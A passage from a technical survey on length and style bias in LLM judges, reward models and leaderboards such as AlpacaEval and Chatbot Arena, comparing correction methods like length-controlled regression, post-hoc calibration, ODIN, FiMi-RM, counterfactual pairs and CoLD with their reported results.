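| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
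| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% → 2.9% | 4.5% → 6.8% |

The researchers measured sensitivity to wording as the normalised standard deviation across prompts, and it fell from 25% to 10%. In percentage points, the results were less consistent. The gap between prompts almost vanished for Mixtral and shrank by three quarters for GPT-4 Turbo, but it fell only from 14 points to 12 for the older GPT-4 and grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The normalised measure improved for the last two models largely because the correction raised their win rates. Some gap may be fair, since an answer that gives as much detail as possible can include useful details.

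*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also reports that length still affects length-controlled scores. The researchers moved the length-controlled win rate of a model based on Llama-3-8B between 23% and 29% by changing only the length limit in its instructions. They argue that many requests have no well-defined proper length, and that evaluators should state the desired length in the prompt.

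Any rule for correcting scores also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave only the excellent ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the short answers' losses to their length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. They added a mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness before length. This lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still over three times the uncorrected rate.

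An alternative correction did much worse. It averages a model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer with its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. The same trick gained 40.8 points under this correction, because one of the two groups can consist of only a few answers.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena's operators applied the same method to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking: the length of each answer in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold passages. For a vote between answers A and B, each feature enters as

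(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

which the operators then normalise. The division makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates a strength for every model and one coefficient for every style feature, and the leaderboard then ranks the models by strength alone.

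| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If length is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the votes. The coefficient for lists falls by nearly three quarters when length is added to the regression. Answers with lists tend to be long, so most of the apparent preference for lists was due to length. The length coefficient could also fall if the regression included another feature correlated with length, such as the number of useful facts.

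Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Markdown mattered more than length for Opus. Controlling for length alone moved it only to 14th, while controlling for markdown alone moved it to 8th.

People cast these votes, so style control removes part of what voters liked. A reader who wants to know which model people enjoy most may prefer the uncorrected ranking. LMSYS presents the method as a way to see style and substance separately.

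The site, now called Arena, still uses the method. According to its *FAQ*, Arena ranks models with Bradley–Terry partly because such features are easy to add. Arena also maintains its style-controlled table for text. In 2026, a user, andreferretti, reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that the published data lacked a recent Gemini model, and a staff member updated the data by hand.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

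A length coefficient estimated from one kind of request may be wrong for another. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking, without style control, the default for search while it studied the difference.

Operators choose which features to control for based on what they suspect is biasing the scores. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models sounded more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard from September 2025 that controls for length and markdown, and also for loading time, which isn't a property of the answer.

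### Subtracting the average reward for a given length

The AlpacaEval regression needs to know which model wrote each answer and which prompt it answered. That suits a leaderboard, but a reward model has to score any answer to any prompt. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, therefore use only the scores and the lengths. They assume that each score has two parts:

score = calibrated reward + bonus(length)

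To estimate the bonus, they score a large batch of answers and calculate the average score at each length. The simple way is to average the scores of all answers within a fixed distance of that length. But a narrow window holds too few answers for a reliable average, and a wide one mixes lengths that get different bonuses.

Locally weighted regression makes this choice less critical. For each length, it takes a set fraction of the answers nearest in length and fits a straight line to their scores, giving the closest answers the most weight. The line's value at that length is the estimated average score. The fit is repeated several times, with less weight on answers whose scores lie far from the line, so that a few odd scores can't distort the estimate. The last step is to subtract the estimated average for each answer's length from its score.

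Suppose a reward model gives a 2,000-character answer a score of 2.4 and a 600-character answer to the same prompt a score of 1.9. The longer answer leads by 0.5 points, which gives it a 62% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. Calibration subtracts the average score for answers of about the same length. If that average is 2.0 for the longer answer and 1.2 for the shorter one, the calibrated rewards are 0.4 and 0.7. The shorter answer now leads by 0.3 points and has a 57% chance of winning.

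The method needs no human labels or retraining. Huang and colleagues calibrated 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor, and they report that a few hundred scored answers are enough for a useful estimate. The method also works when the length bonus doesn't grow at a constant rate. For example, a reward model's scores might rise with length up to 1,500 characters and then level off, a pattern that a fixed deduction per character can't match.

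### Results on benchmarks, rankings and training

Huang and colleagues first tried the method on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. When they deducted 0.001 from each score for every character in the answer before calibrating, accuracy rose by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. With calibration alone, five models lost accuracy, by about one point at most.

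Calibration nearly removed the correlation between score and length, reducing its average absolute value from 0.29 to 0.02. The fixed deduction alone reduced that average only to 0.21, because it made some reward models favour short answers.

In the second test, eight reward models with a clear length bias ranked 184 language models by their AlpacaEval answers. Calibration brought the rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's and worked about as well as the AlpacaEval regression. The calibrated scores also varied less when the language models were told to be brief or detailed, with a spread of 9% to 12% across the eight reward models, compared with 12% to 38% under the fixed deduction.

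The version that had done best on RewardBench did poorly on AlpacaEval, with a spread of 12% to 26%. The researchers think this is because AlpacaEval's answers differ more in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, but fewer than 40% of AlpacaEval pairs do, so the same deduction per character has a larger effect. A developer who tuned a penalty on one dataset would have to retune it for another.

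The third test used the scores to train models. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five answers from a small open model, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. Huang and colleagues did this with two open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and two reward models. Training on calibrated scores instead of the original ones raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and about 7 for Gemma.

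These gains are less impressive than they look, because the final metric also corrects for length, which favors a policy trained on length-corrected scores. More convincing evidence comes from eight ordinary benchmarks, including tests of knowledge and mathematics. DPO lowered performance on them in every setting, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3 for Gemma, and calibration made the drop smaller. The fixed deduction, a simple baseline, also helped, so the extra benefit of the more careful method is smaller in training than in ranking.

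The procedure can also be applied to features other than length. When Huang and colleagues replaced length with a count of markdown elements, average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.86 points. This was a smaller gain than they got with length, which they take as a sign that length bias is more common than markdown bias.

### Calibrating a judge through its probabilities

A closed commercial judge such as GPT-4 gives no reward score, but some judges return the probability that one answer is better, which is enough for a correction. Huang and colleagues convert each probability into log-odds, which equal the difference between the two answers' rewards under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then estimate the average log-odds for each difference in length, again by locally weighted regression, and subtract this average from the original log-odds.

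For instance, if GPT-4 gives an answer a 60% chance of beating the baseline, and answers that exceed the baseline's length by the same amount have average log-odds of 0.5, the corrected probability is 48%, the same as before. Applied to the original AlpacaEval judge, this correction produced rankings that matched Chatbot Arena about as well as the official length-controlled version did, without using information about which model wrote each answer.

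The approach needs graded probabilities. A judge that returns only "A" or "B" has log-odds of plus or minus infinity, and subtracting 0.5 from infinity changes nothing. A user would have to either ask the judge the same question several times and use the share of verdicts each answer receives, which takes more compute, or fit a regression to many verdicts, as Arena does with votes.

### Separating quality from biases that several judges share

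All the methods so far need someone to name the suspect feature in advance. With several judges, it may be possible to correct scores without naming it, even though taking a vote or an average doesn't remove a bias that the judges share.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as the result of hidden influences: the answer's true quality and one or more confounders, such as length or tone, that sway several judges at once. The method takes a table of scores, with one row per answer and one column per judge, and computes how strongly each pair of judges agrees after allowing for all the others. It then splits the pattern of agreement into a few direct links between particular judges and broad patterns across many judges, which a small number of hidden influences could produce.

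The last step is to decide which hidden influence is quality. Zhao and colleagues pick the one that explains the most shared variation in the scores, reasoning that confounders are usually weaker or affect only some of the judges. They then weight each judge by how closely its scores follow that influence. A second version, for categorical verdicts, sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once quality and confounders are fixed. It infers the hidden influences from how the groups' scores vary together.

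The researchers tested both versions with 11 to 20 small judges, none above 14 billion parameters. The first version had the lowest error on each of six datasets with numerical scores. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority voting on one dataset. Simple averaging did better than voting on that dataset, and the first version reduced error by 9% compared with averaging. Across the six datasets, that reduction ranged from 5% to 33%.

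The second version beat every established method on five of six datasets with categories or preferences, and came a close second on the sixth. The first version was less dependable. It reached only 54% on a dataset of preferences from Reddit, compared with 63% for a simple average.

The method also made scores less sensitive to superficial features added to the answers. A fake citation moved the simple average by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale and the corrected score by 0.23, about 30% less. Emojis and decorative formatting moved the simple average by 0.51 points and the corrected score by 0.38, about 25% less.

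Length seems to be among the confounders that the method finds, though the evidence varies between datasets. In a dataset of peer reviews, one hidden influence had a correlation of 0.49 with text length and another had one of −0.46. In a safety dataset, the strongest correlation with length was only 0.12. Zhao and colleagues offer these correlations to help with interpretation and don't claim that length causes the confounder.

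The method can fail because it identifies quality as the largest source of variation the judges share. If most of the judges strongly prefer long answers and can only weakly tell which answers are good, that source is length. The method would then treat length as quality and give the most weight to the most biased judges. For doubtful cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest either checking against a small set of answers that people have rated or choosing the influence that affects all the judges most evenly. The second safeguard would not help against a length bias that all the judges share equally.

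### Does subtraction remove real information too?

Longer answers are sometimes better, and correcting for length then removes credit they earned. Huang and colleagues instead assume that, on average, answers of any two lengths have equal true quality. If that holds, any rise in the average score with length is bias, and subtracting it is exactly right.

When the method fails, it subtracts too much. The grader described earlier raises scores by 0.5 points per 100 words, and only 0.2 of that is bias, but calibration removes the full 0.5. A long answer then has to be better than the average long answer to beat an average short one, even if long answers in that dataset really are better.

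The regressions for AlpacaEval and Arena are less exposed to this problem because they include a term for each model's strength, so a model that is better in general can keep its advantage even if it also writes more. They can't separate the effect of length from differences in quality that vary with length within one model's answers. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. It acknowledged that its analysis can't account for this and planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

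Huang and colleagues reply that calibration changes little when there is little to correct, since it reversed fewer verdicts for reward models whose scores correlated less with length. This shows that the method is harmless for a grader whose scores don't follow length. But if the better answers in a dataset were also longer, the scores of a grader that correctly recognised them would correlate strongly with length, and the method would make a large correction that wasn't needed.

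Their accuracy results are a better reply. If the subtraction had mostly removed real information, the reward models would have agreed less often with the known answers on RewardBench, but nearly all of them agreed more often. Dubois and colleagues make a similar argument from the closer match with Chatbot Arena, though they concede that comparing answers as if they were equally long is a simplification. Both results are averages over a benchmark, so either correction could fix many verdicts on chatty answers and still introduce a smaller number of errors on tutorials.

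A single correction for length also treats all added words alike. Some judges penalise padding and others reward elaboration. If one judge did both, its average score might hardly change with length, and all these methods would leave its scores uncorrected.

Huang and colleagues do offer a partial correction, which multiplies the estimated average by a constant before subtracting it. In the example above, the right constant would be 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. Finding it requires people to judge the quality of a set of answers without regard to length, which takes up the human time that automatic graders are meant to save.

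## Can a reward model be trained not to reward length?

Training can remove most of a reward model's preference for length, and policies trained on the corrected scores usually write shorter answers that win at least as often. Post-hoc calibration uses only an answer's score and length. The methods here change the reward model itself, which also takes the answer's text as input, so in principle it can stop rewarding length while still rewarding what the extra words contribute. Some add a component that absorbs the effect of length, others estimate that effect and train the model to remove it, and others change the preference data. These methods can overcorrect, and some attempts produced reward models that favour short answers or rank answers less accurately than before.

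### A disposable component that learns length

In 2023, Shen and colleagues trained a reward model alongside a second model that was meant to learn only length and could then be discarded. Their design, called a product of experts, multiplies the two models' predictions. The main expert is an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters, and the bias-only expert has 560 million. The bias-only expert trains at a higher learning rate, because small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns. Random noise in its input also obscures the meaning of the text.

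Multiplying the two experts' probabilities has the same effect as adding their score gaps. With σ(z) standing for 1 / (1 + e^−z), the combined prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(main gap + bias gap)

The main expert receives a training signal from each pair in proportion to the probability that the two experts together give to the answer the raters rejected. Suppose the bias-only expert scores the longer answer 2 points higher and the main expert scores both answers equally. If the raters preferred the longer answer, the experts together give it a probability of 88%, so the signal is 0.12. If the raters preferred the shorter one, the signal is 0.88, about seven times as strong. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs where length doesn't predict the raters' choice. After training, Shen and colleagues discard the bias-only expert and use the main one to supply the rewards for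 PPO.

They tested this on Anthropic's HH conversations with Alpaca, a small chatbot built on Meta's Llama. PPO against an ordinary reward model made the answers 34% longer, while PPO against the main expert made them 14% longer. In a direct comparison, human raters gave the second policy a 57.5% win rate, counting ties as half a win, though they rated only a limited number of answers. In a version based on another open model, BLOOMZ, ranking accuracy rose only from 66.9% to 67.5%, and the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24, so much of the bias remained. The experiments predate the length-controlled win rate.

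This design doesn't specify length as the small expert's target, so the expert learns whatever is easy, which could include some real signs of quality. In a comparison of model sizes, a bias-only expert with 7.1 billion parameters ranked 66.7% of pairs correctly, against 67.5% for the main expert. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longer answer would be right only 58% of the time on a split of the same conversations. The larger bias-only expert had evidently learned a good deal besides length. A small one is safer, but the developer has no direct way to see what it has learned.

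ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, targets length explicitly. It gives a single language model two heads, final layers that each turn the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. Training pushes the length head's score to correlate with length and the quality head's score to be uncorrelated with it, while the two heads together learn to predict the raters' choices. The length head is then discarded, and the quality head provides the reward.

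Three research teams later retrained ODIN to compare it with their own methods, and their results differed. On the Anthropic conversations, Zhao and colleagues found that it hardly reduced the bias. Their ordinary reward model was 21 percentage points more accurate when the raters had preferred the longer answer than when they had preferred the shorter one, and with ODIN the gap was still 19 points. On WebGPT, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found that ODIN overcorrected, changing the gap from 45 points to −6, while overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 57.9%. Kim and colleagues found that it halved the length of the policy's answers but lowered the length-controlled win rate below that of the model before PPO. None of these teams had much reason to tune ODIN carefully, but the varied results still suggest that the strength of such a correction needs to be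 set separately for each model and dataset.

### A length term in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model and therefore no head to discard. Ryan Park and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2024, which adds a fixed length term to DPO's prediction:

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(implicit reward gap + α × length gap)

The length gap is the preferred answer's length minus the rejected one's, and the developer chooses the constant α. If α is 0.002 per token and the preferred answer is 500 tokens longer, the length term is 1. The formula then already predicts the raters' choice with 73% probability, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. If the preferred answer is 500 tokens shorter, the term is −1 and the policy has more to learn. The length term plays the same role as a bias-only expert, with α as its only parameter.

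SimPO, a later relative of DPO, instead averages the policy's log-probabilities over the tokens, so an answer's implicit reward doesn't depend on its number of tokens. The preference labels can still have a length bias. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy with SimPO, replacing labels from an ordinary reward model with labels from a corrected one shortened the average answer from 711 to 549 characters and slightly raised the length-controlled win rate, from 53.7% to 55.0%.

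### Letting the prompt decide

All of these designs suppress length equally for every prompt, although the Git tutorial needs its length and the answer about 91 doesn't. Bu and colleagues blame this for the drop in accuracy that they saw with ODIN. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation, keeps the length head and adds a third head, which reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

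reward = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

Suppose a long answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 2.0, while a short one has 1.3 and 0.5. If the prompt asks for a tutorial and the weight on length, w, is 0.4, the long answer wins 1.8 to 1.5. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question and w is 0.05, the short answer wins by about 1.33 to 1.10.

Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, starting from the chatbot Vicuna-7B, and then used them to train policies. They also tried the simplest data correction, balancing the training pairs by length. The two middle columns split the test pairs roughly by which answer the raters preferred. The policy's answers averaged 198 tokens before it was trained with a reward model.

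| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Policy's answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 81% | 36% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 56% | 63% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 55% | 61% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 70% | 53% | 228 |

The adaptive model is the only one that is more accurate than the ordinary model, and it achieves this by keeping some of the preference for length. Whether it should keep that preference depends on the raters, because the prompt head learns from their choices. If they favour long answers to a certain kind of question out of habit, the prompt head will learn to reward length there. The model's higher agreement with the same raters can't show whether this has happened.

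GPT-4o compared each policy with the one trained on ordinary rewards. The adaptive policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, ODIN won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced-data policy won 25% and lost 45%. Bu and colleagues report no length-controlled win rate, but the adaptive policy's answers were shorter than its opponent's, so a judge biased toward longer answers would have favored the opponent. The test probably had only about 100 questions, since every reported share within each half is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 questions per half. With so few questions, a lead of 37% to 28% could easily be chance.

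The method adds less than 1% to the time needed to score an answer. Bu and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, some combinations of model and data showed no length exploitation.

### Fitting the bias before removing it

ODIN and the adaptive method both measure the effect of length with an ordinary correlation, which detects only linear relationships. Suppose a reward model's average scores are 0 for 100-token answers, 1 for 200-token answers and 0 for 300-token answers. The correlation between length and score is zero, so a penalty on that correlation does nothing, even though length determines the average score.

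FiMi-RM, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, first learns how a reward model's scores vary with length. In the first stage, they train an ordinary reward model and deliberately let it acquire a length bias. In the second stage, they train a tiny fitting model, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict the reward model's scores from the length of each answer alone. The fitting model can therefore learn only the typical score at each length, a curve much like the one that post-hoc calibration estimates.

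In the third stage, the reward model resumes training to predict the raters' choices while keeping the correlation between its scores and the fitted curve as low as possible. In the example above, the curve is also 0, 1, 0, so the scores correlate perfectly with it and the penalty takes effect. The two models take turns training for eight steps each, so that the curve keeps following whatever bias remains. The procedure takes less time than ordinary training (32 minutes against 43 in one test) because updating the fitting model takes little compute.

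The paper's first version describes the fitted curve in three phases. Below 100 tokens, reward rises almost linearly with length. Between 100 and 200 tokens, it rises more slowly and with some fluctuation. Above 200 tokens, the relation is erratic and hard to tell from noise. These phases come from one reward model on one dataset, which may have had too few long answers to determine the curve at those lengths. The abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 no longer mentions phases, only that the relation is non-linear.

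The next table gives the first version's results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, trained on about 30,000 of the Anthropic pairs. The policy generated eight answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, the reward model picked one, and GPT-4 compared the picked answer with one from the same policy without selection.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length (characters) |
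|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% | 70.3% | 752 |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 71.6% | 550 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% | 72.8% | 660 |

FiMi-RM nearly closes the gap between the two kinds of pair but lowers overall accuracy by about 2 points. Some loss is expected on a test set where the longer answer is right more than half the time, because the reward model relies less on a cue that predicts the labels. The effect on policies varies. When the reward models labelled data for DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 68.1% to 70.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and hardly changed for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The revised version of the paper reports a much larger gain, from 58.8% to 67.4%, under full reinforcement learning with GRPO, a variant of PPO. The average answer also shortened from 1,285 to 999 characters. This pattern would be consistent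 with the bias doing more damage when a policy is optimised harder against the reward model, but the settings differ in other ways too.

The evidence that the curve matters is weaker. In the revised version's best-of-8 test, the length-controlled win rate was 69.3% with the ordinary reward model and 72.6% with FiMi-RM. Replacing the fitting model with a straight line gave 71.7%, which is nearly three quarters of the gain, and produced even shorter answers. The 0.9-point difference between the two is too small to trust on 805 instructions. A polynomial, which can also fit a curve, did worse than no correction.

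### Changing the preference data

In a paper published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, Kim and colleagues change the reward model's training data but not its design. They use a language model to create counterfactual pairs, in which either length or content varies while the other stays fixed.

Suppose the question is why bread dough rises, and the answer is "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which gets trapped as bubbles." One kind of rewrite keeps the content and changes the length: "The reason dough rises has to do with yeast. The yeast feeds on the sugars that are in the dough, and as it feeds it gives off a gas, carbon dioxide. This gas then gets trapped in the dough in the form of bubbles." A reward model that scores this version higher is rewarding length. Another kind keeps the length and changes the content: "Yeast feeds on proteins in the dough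 and gives off pure oxygen, which gets trapped as bubbles." This version has the same 17 words as the original in number, so the reward model can't use length to tell them apart and has to use the facts.

The answers in a pair need only be roughly equal in length. Kim and colleagues sort answers into five bands, from very short to very long, and treat two answers in the same band as equally long. Over many pairs of equal length, any preference that remains has to come from something other than length. The researchers use the length rewrites to find pairs where changing only the length reverses the reward model's preference, then retrain the model on selected counterfactuals.

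To test the result, they trained policies with PPO from OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and compared them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| Ordinary reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| Counterfactual pairs | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

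The plain win rate is the most convincing figure because AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour longer answers, yet the policy trained on counterfactuals won more often than the ordinary policy with answers about half as long. Brevity alone doesn't explain this result, since ODIN's answers were shorter and lost heavily.

Kim and colleagues also report that the retrained models stayed competitive with the ordinary model in overall accuracy on RewardBench and did much better on Chatbot Arena pairs where voters had preferred a clearly shorter answer. However, the retraining has to update the whole model. A version that adjusted only a small set of added weights chose the shorter answer in 24.8% of those pairs.

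The gain may not all come from removing length bias. Pairs like the one about oxygen also teach the reward model to detect factual errors, which would help even if it had no length bias. The method also assumes that a rewrite can change length without changing anything else. The longer answer about yeast is also duller, so a reward model that learned to score it lower would have learned something about style.

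### Training against many biases at once

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of counterfactual pairs from one bias to twelve, including length, citations, formatting, assertiveness and emotional tone. It applies the idea to both reward models and LLM judges that write out a verdict, and introduces JudgeBiasBench, a test for these biases.

The test starts from pairs of answers that people have rated. For stylistic biases such as length, a language model rewrites the worse answer to add the feature and the better answer to remove it. The researchers then drop the pair if a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finds that the better answer is no longer better. The score is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong. Unlike the excess measure described earlier, the score doesn't subtract the verdicts that would have changed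 by chance.

For length, this share was 11% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 31% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 66% for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the reward models it ranged from 12.5% to 38%. The two lowest shares came from second-generation Skywork models, trained on a larger and more carefully filtered set of preferences, while an earlier Skywork model reached 22%. Better data may therefore reduce length bias without any special method. The true figures could be higher, because only 291 of the 500 length pairs passed the check by Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model favoured longer answers in Soumik's tests, so it would tend to discard pairs where length misled it.

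For training, Zhou and colleagues have GPT-4o write additional bad answers to each prompt. Each one contains a subtle error and plays up one of the biasing features. GPT-4o then checks its own work, which removes 11.9% of the examples. A reward model learns to score the good answer above the whole group:

loss = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the score of the good answer, s₋ is the score of the original bad answer, and the sᵢ are the scores of the added bad answers. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences between the scores. Without the added answers, and with τ equal to 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A judge that writes verdicts learns first by imitating a few examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, then by reinforcement learning, with a point for each correct verdict.

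The share of correct verdicts lost, averaged over the biases that apply to each model, fell from 33.3% to 12.2% for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B and from 31.2% to 9.3% for one built on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the improvement came from adding biased examples to the training data. Adding them under a conventional loss lowered the Qwen figure to 14.4%, while the new loss without them lowered it only to 30.4%. For a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B that writes its verdicts, the same reinforcement learning left the figure at 20.7% without the biased examples and 10.8% with them. Zhou and colleagues don't break these results down by bias, and they trained no policy on the corrected rewards, so the effect on answer length is unknown.

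Ordinary accuracy held up fairly well. The Qwen reward model's score rose from 89.9% to 90.6% on RewardBench but fell from 60.9% to 58.3% on JudgeBench, the set of hard questions with checkable answers.

After the training, all three judges were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals. This looks like overcorrection, because a judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. The stylistic features appear in the bad answers in both the training data and the test, so a judge can do well by treating length or a citation as a sign of a bad answer. The check by Gemini 2.5 Pro may explain part of the difference, since it keeps altered pairs that a strong model can still judge correctly. Adding the features to the better answer, as Lukassen and colleagues did with padding, would show whether the judges had become neutral or had reversed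 their bias.

### Length bias in step-by-step mathematics

Process reward models score each step of a solution rather than the whole answer. Developers use them to choose the soundest of many attempts at a mathematical problem. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened individual steps by repeating them or having a language model reword them, without changing the logic. The longer steps received higher scores.

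CoLD corrects a step's score with three additions: a fixed deduction per token, a bias estimator and joint training of the estimator with the reward model. The estimator resembles Shen and colleagues' bias-only expert, down to the noise in its input, and looks for wordy phrasing as well as raw length. Joint training pushes the reward model's correlation with length towards zero and the estimator's as far from zero as possible. The corrected score can be written as

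corrected score = σ(b) × (r − c) − α × length

where r is the reward model's score, b is the estimator's output, and c and α are constants. The product σ(b) × r is what training fits to the labels, and σ(b) × c stands for the part that a step would earn from its wording alone. A larger σ(b) lowers the corrected score only when r is below c, and raises it when r is above c. In this formula, the plain deduction is therefore the only part that always counts against length.

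In the main test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the reward model chose one. The reward model was trained on PRM800K, which has human labels for each step, and Math-Shepherd, which has automatic labels.

| Correction | Accuracy, MATH500 | Accuracy, GSM-Plus | Average length of chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 71.0% | 440 |
| Fixed deduction per token | 44.8% | 71.5% | 398 |
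| Product of experts | 45.8% | 72.5% | 369 |
| Adaptive mitigation | 43.0% | 72.2% | 480 |
| CoLD | 49.2% | 73.8% | 258 |

The solutions chosen with CoLD were about 40% shorter and more often correct. The gains were smaller when weaker models wrote the solutions. For MetaMath-Mistral-7B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 37.0% to 37.2%, or one problem out of 500. The estimator can also correct an existing reward model without retraining it. This raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 45.0% to 49.0% with a Qwen process reward model.

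The result is easier to interpret because mathematical answers can be checked, so the score doesn't depend on a rater's taste. Another possible explanation is that long solutions to a given problem may be long because the model got lost, in which case favouring short ones would raise accuracy even with an unbiased reward model. The fixed deduction hardly helped, which is evidence against this explanation, but the size of the deduction may have been poorly chosen. Adaptive mitigation chose longer solutions than no correction did, so a method built for conversation doesn't necessarily suit proofs and calculations.

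### What the methods assume about the bias

| Method | Assumed form of the length effect | What the developer must name in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Anything a small model learns easily from noisy text | Nothing |
| ODIN | Straight line | Length |
| Length term in DPO | Straight line with a chosen slope | Length and the slope |
| Adaptive mitigation | Straight line, with a weight that depends on the prompt | Length |
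| FiMi-RM | Any curve, the same for every prompt | Length |
| Counterfactual pairs | None | Length |
| Bias-aware training | None | Every bias on the list |
| CoLD | Straight line plus a learned pattern of wordiness | Length |

Like post-hoc calibration, ODIN and FiMi-RM assume that long and short answers in a dataset are equally good on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false. The problem is less severe because the reward model must still predict the raters' choices. Training on counterfactual pairs doesn't require this assumption, because the two answers in each pair have the same content or the same length, but it does depend on the quality of the rewrites.

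Only the product of experts could remove a bias that nobody has thought of, but because it doesn't target specific biases, nobody can be sure what it removes. Bias-aware training handles the most kinds of bias, but each new one needs its own examples. Kim and colleagues likewise say that extending their method to tone or coherence would mean adding those factors to their causal model.

The win rates don't show which method is best, because they were measured against different opponents. FiMi-RM's 72.8% is against the policy's own unselected answers, while the counterfactual method's 37.2% is against a larger chatbot. Only ODIN was scored in both tests, and it did worse than the newer method each time. The other methods have rarely been compared in the same test. When they were, in CoLD's mathematics experiments, the method designed for that task did best. The reward models were also mostly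 small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

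## Does removing one bias strengthen another?

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding up its quality, a bonus for length and a bonus for sounding confident. A policy writes three answers to a prompt, and best-of-3 keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answer | Quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Score | Score without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
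| Y | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

X wins at first because of its length. Once a developer removes the length bonus, Y wins because of its confidence, and the quality of the chosen answer falls from 2 to 1. Z, the best answer, loses both times. The reward model scored confidence favourably all along, but this didn't change the winner while X was ahead.

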